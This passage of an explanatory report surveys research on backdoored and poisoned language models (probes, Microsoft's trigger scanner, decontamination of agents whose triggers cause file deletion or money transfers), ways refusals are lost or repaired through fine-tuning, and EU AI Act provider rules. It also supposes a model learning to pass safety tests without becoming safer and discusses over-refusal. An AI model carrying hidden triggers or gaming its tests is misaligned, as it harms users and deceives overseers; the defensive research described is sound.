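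*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scores separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

Nobody had to know the trigger to get this result, but a probe can react only when a triggered input arrives. Before the product is released, it therefore has the same difficulty as any other test. Microsoft researchers similarly object, in a paper on their own scanner, that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. The probe is better suited to monitoring a product in use, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

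False alarms then become the main concern. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) evaluated detection on 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each behaviour. In real use, only one input in 100,000 might contain a trigger. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of normal inputs would then raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, and a probe with an AUROC of 99% could easily have that error rate. A clinic could not investigate every alarm, but an agent could respond to one by pausing before a dangerous action, such as sending data to a new address.

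Finding the part of a model that reacts to a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch.

#### Scanning for triggers

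A scanner is meant to recover the trigger from the model itself, before anyone uses it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write the rest. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text, some of which may reproduce poisoned examples. It then collects strings that recur in the text and gives each candidate a score:

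score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × unpredictability + *ζ* × log-probability of the normal answer

The Greek letters set how much each part counts, and a low score is suspicious. Attention means how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string, and it is low for triggers because poisoned models process them almost separately from the rest of the prompt. When a trigger forces a set reply, unpredictability falls and the model's normal answer becomes less probable. The scanner then adds each of the ten most suspicious strings to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

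The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. It does not need to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models would be about 5%. The largest models in the test had 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned their backdoored models without first putting them through thousands of further training steps on a customer's data, so a firm has more reason to trust a scan of the upstream model than one of its derivative.

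Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

The clinic's supplier would also have difficulty with the last step, deciding whether the model is backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. For the decision itself, they used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Neither is designed to detect a recommendation for a brand of ibuprofen, so the supplier would need its own measure, or someone to read the answers that the ten candidates produce.

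Triggers based on a topic rather than a fixed phrase are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to users who are obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. The paper's own detector ranked that text second, behind a meaningless string of digits, so a person reading the top few might have noticed it.

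Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the defender already knew the bad action and needed to find only its trigger. Their methods worked on simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This requires retraining the suspect model, whereas Microsoft's scanner only has to run it.

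### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a two-step method. The defender first fine-tunes the model to add a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains that one away, hoping that the unknown original disappears with it.

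The 115 experiments used Qwen3 8B, an open model, set up as an agent for office work, banking and everyday tasks. The original triggers included the user's location and the language of the request, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and a different action, since a real defender wouldn't know which ones the attacker had used.

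The headline result is that the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, but the detailed counts show that this percentage is based on only 100 of those experiments.

| Result of the first step | Experiments | Share of 100 | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backdoor erased | 56 | 56% | 49% |
| Model still recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 | 19% | 17% |
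| Original backdoor partly survived | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| Original backdoor fully survived | 15 | 15% | 13% |
| Second backdoor did not take hold | 15 | – | 13% |

The paper's appendix describes the 115 as cases where the second backdoor took hold, but then lists 15 where it did not. A defender knows the second trigger, so they can see when the step has failed and try again. This makes 56% a fair estimate for a defender who persists, while the figure for a single attempt is 49%.

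Stopping after the first step could be dangerous. In 8 of the 19 cases in the table's second row, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. That action was also harmful in these experiments, though a real defender could choose a harmless one.

For the second step, Huang and colleagues trained the model to respond properly to the second trigger. In one version, the model carried on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, the model said that it had noticed the trigger and declined the malicious action before carrying on, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

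Huang and colleagues conclude that the second step removes almost all the backdoors that survive the first. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the 40 runs over-represent backdoors that had not fully survived the first step. A success rate below 5% also still leaves some risk. At 4%, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The three test sets are also small, with 16, 26 and 40 tasks, so even zero successes in 26 tasks would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

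The original backdoor never fully survived the first step when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This may not hold outside the experiment. The researchers had trained the models to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" when they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and the defender wouldn't know which type of trigger to choose.

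A model may also contain several backdoors. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in one model, the first step erased only 28 of 78 (36%). The second step cleared 19 of the 21 cases they tested.

#### What remains inside the model

Removing the behaviour did not remove every sign of the backdoor. Huang and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the words those activations made more likely. In one cleaned model, the original trigger no longer caused a money transfer and the final answer was normal, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten at intermediate layers.

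The model apparently still recognised the trigger but no longer acted on it. *LLM Forensics* found a similar separation between detecting a trigger and controlling the response. It is unclear whether a little more training could reconnect the two, but Guo and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, since just ten examples restored refusals that fine-tuning had disrupted.

That possibility affects when a firm should clean a model. If it cleans the upstream model and then fine-tunes it, the later training might revive the backdoor. Cleaning the finished derivative avoids that risk but may damage the product. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the version that simply carried on with the task lowered ordinary task success by about 4 percentage points. Cleaning is also another round of fine-tuning, so it could cause safety drift, and the firm would have to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

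*Compositional Threat Analysis* points to another removal method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A firm that doesn't know when a backdoor entered its model therefore can't tell in advance which defence will work.

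## Can safeguards be made to last, or be repaired after fine-tuning?

In the version of the clinic's story where the safeguard was lost, the upstream developer could have protected the patient before releasing the model, and the software firm could have done so during or after fine-tuning. A company that publishes open weights can act only before release, but one that hosts fine-tuning can act at all three stages because the training runs on its own machines.

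### Hardening a model before release

An upstream developer can try to train a model so that later training won't easily remove its refusals. In a method called TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still works after the simulated attack. Qi and colleagues found in the same year that TAR's durability depended on the test's settings. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported that TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

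Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Hossain, Kowal and colleagues point out in *TamperBench* (2026) that the best last for several hundred when other researchers attack them. They tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, trying 40 settings for each attack on each model. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything is of little use to a criminal if the attack has ruined its abilities. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

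The worst attack took every model above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. Hossain and colleagues attacked the weights those researchers had released, so a faulty reimplementation of the defence can't explain the failures.

These are worst cases. The strongest attacks trained the model on purely harmful data, which an ordinary firm would not do. But a developer about to publish weights has to plan for people who will, as OpenAI did when it made harmful copies of gpt-oss. Such a test should mainly measure how capable the model becomes, since anyone can remove the refusals.

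O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit what a model learns during pre-training. They deleted every document containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, 8.42% of the total. An alternative removes fewer documents by passing the flagged ones to a small classifier and keeping those rated harmless in the training data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

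The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as long as models hardened after pre-training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They ran the attacks themselves, but released the models so that others could try. Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

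Filtering the training data would not have helped the clinic. Its assistant had lost its tendency to urge caution, and removing information about bleeding risks from the data would have made its advice about ibuprofen worse.

### Care during fine-tuning

A downstream developer can mix refusals of harmful requests into its training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *DataRx* that this can backfire. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including medical exam questions, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the harmful compliance rate after fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks.

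| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

BeaverTails and Aegis are both publicly available safety data sets, and a firm could reasonably have picked either. In two of the three models, random examples from Aegis worked better than carefully chosen ones from BeaverTails.

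DataRx looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. It scores each answer by comparing its activations with the average for 100 refusals and the average for 100 harmful answers, and answers closer to the refusals score higher. For each candidate example, it subtracts the score of the model's own answer from the score of the example's refusal, then selects the examples with the largest differences.

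Part of DataRx's advantage over random selection comes from considering only harmful requests paired with refusals, while random selection could pick anything in the data set. Another method with the same restriction reduced Llama's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, about two-thirds of the improvement that DataRx achieved. A firm would therefore get much of the benefit just by discarding the bad examples, although 27.9% is still worse than the rate with no added safety data.

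Adding safety data generally changed task accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests. In models trained on maths problems, this over-refusal generally rose as compliance with harmful requests fell.

Limiting how far the weights move also helps. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, all three models lost more safety on most tasks. The higher rate usually gave better task accuracy, so a firm that chooses settings by accuracy alone will tend to choose the riskier rate.

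A more selective approach removes only the part of each training step that harms safety. Take the task gradient *g* and safety gradient *s* from the one-step formula earlier. A step harms safety when *s*·*g* is negative. In that case, a method called SafeGrad replaces *g* with

*g*′ = *g* − (*s*·*g* / *s*·*s*) *s*

Now *s*·*g*′ = 0, so the step changes safety only through the curvature term. The developer needs a set of safety examples to calculate *s* and has to repeat the correction throughout training.

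Seth and colleagues tested SafeGrad, which they group with the related method Vaccine, and found refusal rates of at least 89% in the four cases they highlight. Several other methods of this type, including TAR when they applied it at this stage, barely beat ordinary fine-tuning.

A hosted service can add its own screening, as Microsoft and OpenAI do. Screening the training data catches openly harmful examples, but the nurses' messages contained none. Testing the finished model is more useful because it can reveal that the model has stopped refusing requests it used to refuse, whatever the cause.

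### Repairing the finished model

The simplest repair is arithmetic on the weights. The firm takes the original model and a copy with extra safety training, and adds part of the difference between them to its own model:

*W*(repaired) = *W*(fine-tuned) + *α* (*W*(extra safety) − *W*(original))

The number *α* sets the strength of the repair. This method, called task arithmetic, takes seconds. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) takes longer because it trains the model to make a set of harmful answers less probable. Seth and colleagues applied both methods to the same damaged models and compared them with SafeGrad, which reruns the fine-tuning from the original model. The table shows average refusal rates on harmful requests.

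| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

A model that refuses everything would score 100%, so a refusal rate of 99% is not necessarily a good result. Another method in the comparison, SCRUB, reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

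#### A medical assistant and a loan adviser

One of their case studies resembles the clinic's case. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Task arithmetic at full strength lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and reduced the score on medical exam questions to 20.7%, below what guessing among four options would give. With *α* = 0.2, it raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% and hardly changed the exam score.

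SafeMERGE, which blends safer weights into only the layers that seem to need them, also reached 72.0%. Its exam score was 53.1%, slightly above the original model's. Both methods recovered about half of the lost refusals.

Repair did much less for the loan model that had stopped refusing discriminatory requests. After a weight repair and an adjustment to its activations at run time, it refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than the original model did, but only 8.3% of prompts about unlawful lending. The percentages are consistent with a test of 24 prompts, which would mean the repair gained two refusals. The original model had also refused just 8.3% of these prompts, so there was hardly any safeguard to restore. A firm in that position needs to teach the model the rule instead of relying on general safety repairs.

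#### Patches for many derivatives

Repairing each derivative separately is expensive for a firm that retrains often. Han and Takahashi designed their Safety Direction Adapter to be computed once and added to any derivative of the same model. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and take the difference between the average activations as a direction, *v*. For a weight table *W*, the patch is

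Δ*W* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

With *λ* = 0.2, the part of the table's output along *v* grows by 20% and the rest stays the same. Finding *v* takes a minute or two on one graphics processor.

Across eight models from the Llama 3.2 1B family, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, compared with 55.8 for the original. The score for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 30.0 to 27.9. On derivatives of Qwen3 1.7B, a stronger version of the patch cut the score for answering such requests from 26.3 to 4.6, which would make an assistant useless for many medical questions.

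The patch did less for Llama 3.1 8B, where safety rose by 1.3 points and the score on harmless requests fell by 4.4. Even that safety gain is doubtful, because the three AI judges that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them, and relying on just one judge could turn a safety gain into a loss.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) also reuse one repair across a family of models. They deliberately weaken a copy of a safe model, then train a LoRA add-on that makes the copy behave safely again. They keep the add-on's changes only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. For each new derivative, they learn one number per layer that sets how strongly to apply the change.

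Across five models and four tasks, such as sorting news stories, average harmful compliance rose from 32.21% to 39.91% after fine-tuning, then fell by 11.48 points to 28.44% after the repair. Task accuracy stayed at about 90%. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points in Llama 3 8B to 21.5 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

Estimates of how much harmful compliance remains after repair depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5 7B, the main judge put harmful compliance at about 43% after fine-tuning and 32% after repair. A second judge marked a sample of 2,400 answers from each version and found 80 harmful answers (3.3%) before repair and 11 (0.5%) after. Both judges found fewer harmful answers after the SafeGene repair, but a firm could not use either figure to decide whether its model was safe enough. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for over-refusal before relying on the method.

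Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic figures in *NeST*. They find the neurons, or single units of the network, whose activity best separates harmful from harmless prompts. They then group neurons that respond alike and train one shared adjustment for each group, so the repair trains only about 400,000 numbers on average. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers.

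Researchers applied NeST to ten public derivatives, one from each of ten original models. On average, the originals complied with 44.5% of harmful requests, the derivatives with 53.8%, and the repaired derivatives with 0.8%. For a medical derivative of Llama 3.2 3B, repair cut the rate from 64.7% to 0.4%. The rates before repair are high because the test used jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests with role-play and similar tricks. Since the repaired models did far better than the originals, NeST must have added safety as well as restoring what fine-tuning removed.

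To measure how much NeST reduces a model's abilities, Behrouzi and colleagues applied it to the original models. Average scores fell from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on general knowledge. A clinic cannot tell from these results whether a repaired medical derivative still gives good medical answers.

The reported over-refusal rate of 0.9% comes from 500 ordinary reasoning questions, so it does not show how often a repaired model refuses legitimate questions that sound dangerous. A nurse who asks how much paracetamol is fatal has a good reason, but a model trained to refuse might not answer. The measured rate of harmful compliance also depends on which model judges the responses. For the repaired Qwen3 4B, it was 0.0% according to one guard model and 11.0% according to another.

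#### What happens when someone else tests a repair

The figures for the Safety Direction Adapter, SafeGene and NeST all come from the teams that built them, and repairs often do worse when other researchers test them. SafetyLock's developers reported that their method, which adjusts activations while a model runs, cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%. Han and Takahashi applied it to their Llama models and measured a safety gain of 5.8 points, while the score for answering harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 16.2.

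RESTA, a form of task arithmetic, did better in that test, gaining 5.9 points with little downside. But on the medical model that Seth and colleagues repaired, RESTA raised refusals by 2.5 points on one benchmark and lowered them by 5 on another. Such comparisons can also be unfair, since Han and Takahashi were presenting a rival method and used SafetyLock and RESTA at fixed strengths.

The outside evidence for SafeMERGE is more consistent. Besides the medical result, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced harmful compliance in Qwen2.5 7B from 47.5% to 37.8%, with no loss of task accuracy. They had a reason to favour SafeGene, so they are unlikely to have overstated SafeMERGE's benefit. A firm that tries SafeMERGE can reasonably hope for a partial repair with little loss of accuracy.

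### A re-testing routine

For the clinic's supplier, a workable routine would be:

1. Before fine-tuning, set the pass marks and test the original model. Use general harmful requests, questions from the product's own field, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Save every answer.
2. After fine-tuning, run the same tests on the exact version intended for release, both by itself and inside the finished product with its instructions and filters.
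3. Compare the two models prompt by prompt. Ask a pharmacist to read the medical answers without knowing which model wrote them.
4. If the model fails, start with a weak repair, then rerun everything, including the tests of task accuracy and over-refusal.
5. Release only the version that passed, and keep the previous one ready to restore.
6. Repeat the tests after any change to the weights, add-ons, chat template, instructions or filters. When a user reports a dangerous answer, add that question to the test.

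The firm should set aside some prompts for a final check. If it tries ten repair strengths and picks the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of their prompts to build the patch and the rest to test it.

The number of medical questions also matters. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 questions about drug interactions, its true rate of dangerous answers to questions of that kind is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would get through all 300 without one only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The same result on 30 questions would rule out only rates above about 10%.

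#### Systems that keep learning after release

This routine works only if the weights stay fixed between tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users who argue with a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when they do. Even without an attack, the refusal test it passed before release no longer reflects its behavior. An assistant that only stores notes about its users does not have this problem, because its weights stay the same and its owner can delete a bad note.

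One proposed remedy is to limit how much a model may change after its safety tests and to re-test it automatically if it exceeds that limit. The size of the change in its weights would be a poor measure, because the direction of the change also matters. Repeating the safety tests is a more direct check, but if the model also learns from the test conversations, it may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

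In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that learning of this kind had not yet reached the leading models on a large scale. A supplier that wants its assistant to improve can avoid most of the difficulty by collecting users' corrections, training a separate copy on them, and testing that copy before it replaces the old version. This delays improvements, so a nurse who corrects the assistant on Monday may see the same mistake until the next tested version arrives.

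## When does EU law treat a modified model as the modifier's own?

Whether EU law requires a supplier to re-test its fine-tuned model depends on the supplier's role under that law. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns the main duties to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as a clinic, uses a system in its work and has fewer duties.

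The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and high-risk AI systems. General-purpose models can do many tasks and form part of many products. High-risk systems are used where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells a product built on it is usually the provider of the system but not of the model.

### The one-third threshold for models

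The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results, and give useful information to firms that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that the largest models carry "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

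Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the firm that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

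The Commission measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and a firm then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. The clinic's supplier would use roughly that many if it trained for four epochs on 5,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each.

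| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning uses about two millionths of the threshold, so it does not make the supplier the model's provider on this criterion. Both calculations use the same number of weights, so only the token counts need comparing. The supplier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

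If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴), because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²), because the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³. Most originals will have used more computing than these minimums, so the fixed threshold is usually stricter than a third of the original's actual computing. In the example, the fixed threshold would be 3.3 × 10²², still about 8,000 times the computing used for the fine-tuning.

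When EU law treats a modified model as the modifier's own, the modifier's technical documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary only the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Those duties are hard to confine to the modification, because testing a modified model means testing the whole model.

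#### Small changes that the threshold misses

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its safety has changed, since fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples can be enough to remove most of its refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which compares several possible triggers for regulation, points out that a computing threshold would miss someone who removes safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. A developer could also stop just below the threshold or arrange its training to use less computing. A threshold based on the amount of training data has similar problems, and would also miss modifications that don't involve fine-tuning.

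The guidelines also have no rule for adding up modifications made by successive firms, because they compare each one with the original model. If one firm modifies a model using a fifth of the computing used to train the original, and a second firm does the same to the result, neither reaches the one-third threshold, although together they have used two fifths.

But the threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is wider. A firm that used a few hundred examples to remove the refusals from a model with systemic risk could well have changed that risk significantly, which would make it a provider under the wording of the test, however little computing it used. The European Commission takes a narrower view in its FAQ on the guidelines, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. The guidelines are not binding,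 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, an ordinary firm can probably rely on the threshold, because the Commission has undertaken to base its enforcement on the guidelines, but someone who deliberately removes safeguards from one of the largest models would be unwise to rely on it.

#### The case for a crude threshold

Before training starts, a firm can calculate how much computing power it will use, but not how much the model's safety will change. The Commission accepts computing estimates within 30%. If legal status depended on a safety score instead, whether a firm counted as a provider could depend on which judge scored the model.

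A lower threshold would also affect many people, because even a small model can have hundreds of public derivatives, many of them made by individuals or small teams with no compliance staff. The Commission argues that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. It made the threshold relative to treat modifiers of small and large models alike. It expects few modifiers to reach the threshold for now, and may change it as modifiers use more computing.

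The best argument for leaving the threshold alone is that lowering it would do little for safety. Suppose the Commission lowered it so far that the clinic's supplier became a model provider. Unless the model carried systemic risk, the supplier would have to describe its modification and its data, but none of the four duties would set a minimum standard for the assistant's answers about warfarin. If the supplier released its derivative under a free and open-source licence with public weights, it could be exempt from most of the documentation.

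Another approach is to classify modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to treat system prompts, document retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking would count as substantial. This would cover someone who deliberately and cheaply removes safeguards. It would be less effective when safeguards are lost by accident, because a firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand polite messages would naturally regard its changes as minor.

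The Commission justifies putting systemic-risk duties on those who make large changes to a model partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes and include them in its own risk assessment, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most advanced models, so this would not lead a developer to check what a clinic's assistant tells patients about ibuprofen.

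#### Two cases where computing matters less

With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the customer or the host modified the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor, which favours treating the host as the modifier.

A firm can also become a model's provider without modifying it. Suppose a developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other products. If a firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the firm as the model's provider. The firm then has all of a provider's duties, even though it may know almost nothing about how the model was trained. A supplier should therefore check whether the licence excludes the EU before it calculates how much compute its modification used.

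### High-risk systems and Article 25

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. It can also be high-risk if its use is on a list in the Act. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring and CV sorting as examples, so a loan adviser like the one Seth and colleagues tested could be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet standards for data quality and accuracy, and keep monitoring the system after they sell it.

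Article 25 of the Act sets out when these duties pass to someone else. In the wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, the rule applies to "any distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party". Such a party becomes the provider in any of three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use, although the companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
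2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The definition does not depend on the amount of computing used, so a large training run might not qualify, and fine-tuning on a hundred examples could if it made a compliant system unsafe.

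This definition fits the evidence on safety drift much better than the one-third threshold does, but it is harder to use. A hospital that fine-tunes a high-risk system it has bought may have to repeat the safety tests just to find out whether it has become the provider. If it doesn't test, it could take on a provider's duties without knowing it.

Providers can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying changes in advance. If a system keeps learning after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them, and their effects on performance, in its original assessment and documentation. This helps when the system's weights change within tested limits, but less so when nobody can predict the effects of the next round of training.

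The third situation depends on what the original provider intended the system to do. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy), a provider that markets a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be presumed to intend those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A vendor that advertises its chatbot with examples from hospitals may therefore be the provider of a high-risk system before any customer repurposes it.

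### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The biggest change for modifiers is that the omnibus postponed Chapter III, Section 3 of the Act, along with most of the other high-risk rules. That section includes Article 25, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

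| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, with Commission fines from 2 August 2026 | Yes, but models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
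| Ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk rules for regulated products, including Article 25 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The two delays are sixteen and twelve months long, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The recitals, or explanatory notes, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delays to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. The law firm COBALT warns companies in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) not to overlook the transparency duties, which the omnibus did not postpone in the same way.

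#### Stronger duties to share information

The omnibus also rewrote the parts of Article 25 that deal with cooperation. When a new provider takes over a high-risk system, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help. The amended text lists three kinds of help, where they are relevant:

- technical documentation that is good enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
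- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

This help is close to what a firm needs to work out whether fine-tuning has damaged a model. With the known failure modes, the firm would know which questions to ask, and technical access could let it compare the original and modified versions prompt by prompt. But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will have an obvious reason to specify this.

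Under a separate paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Companies that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model therefore seems to need a written agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, including firms it may never hear of. A standard licence might serve as the agreement, but it could hardly cover technical access for a customer the developer doesn't know.

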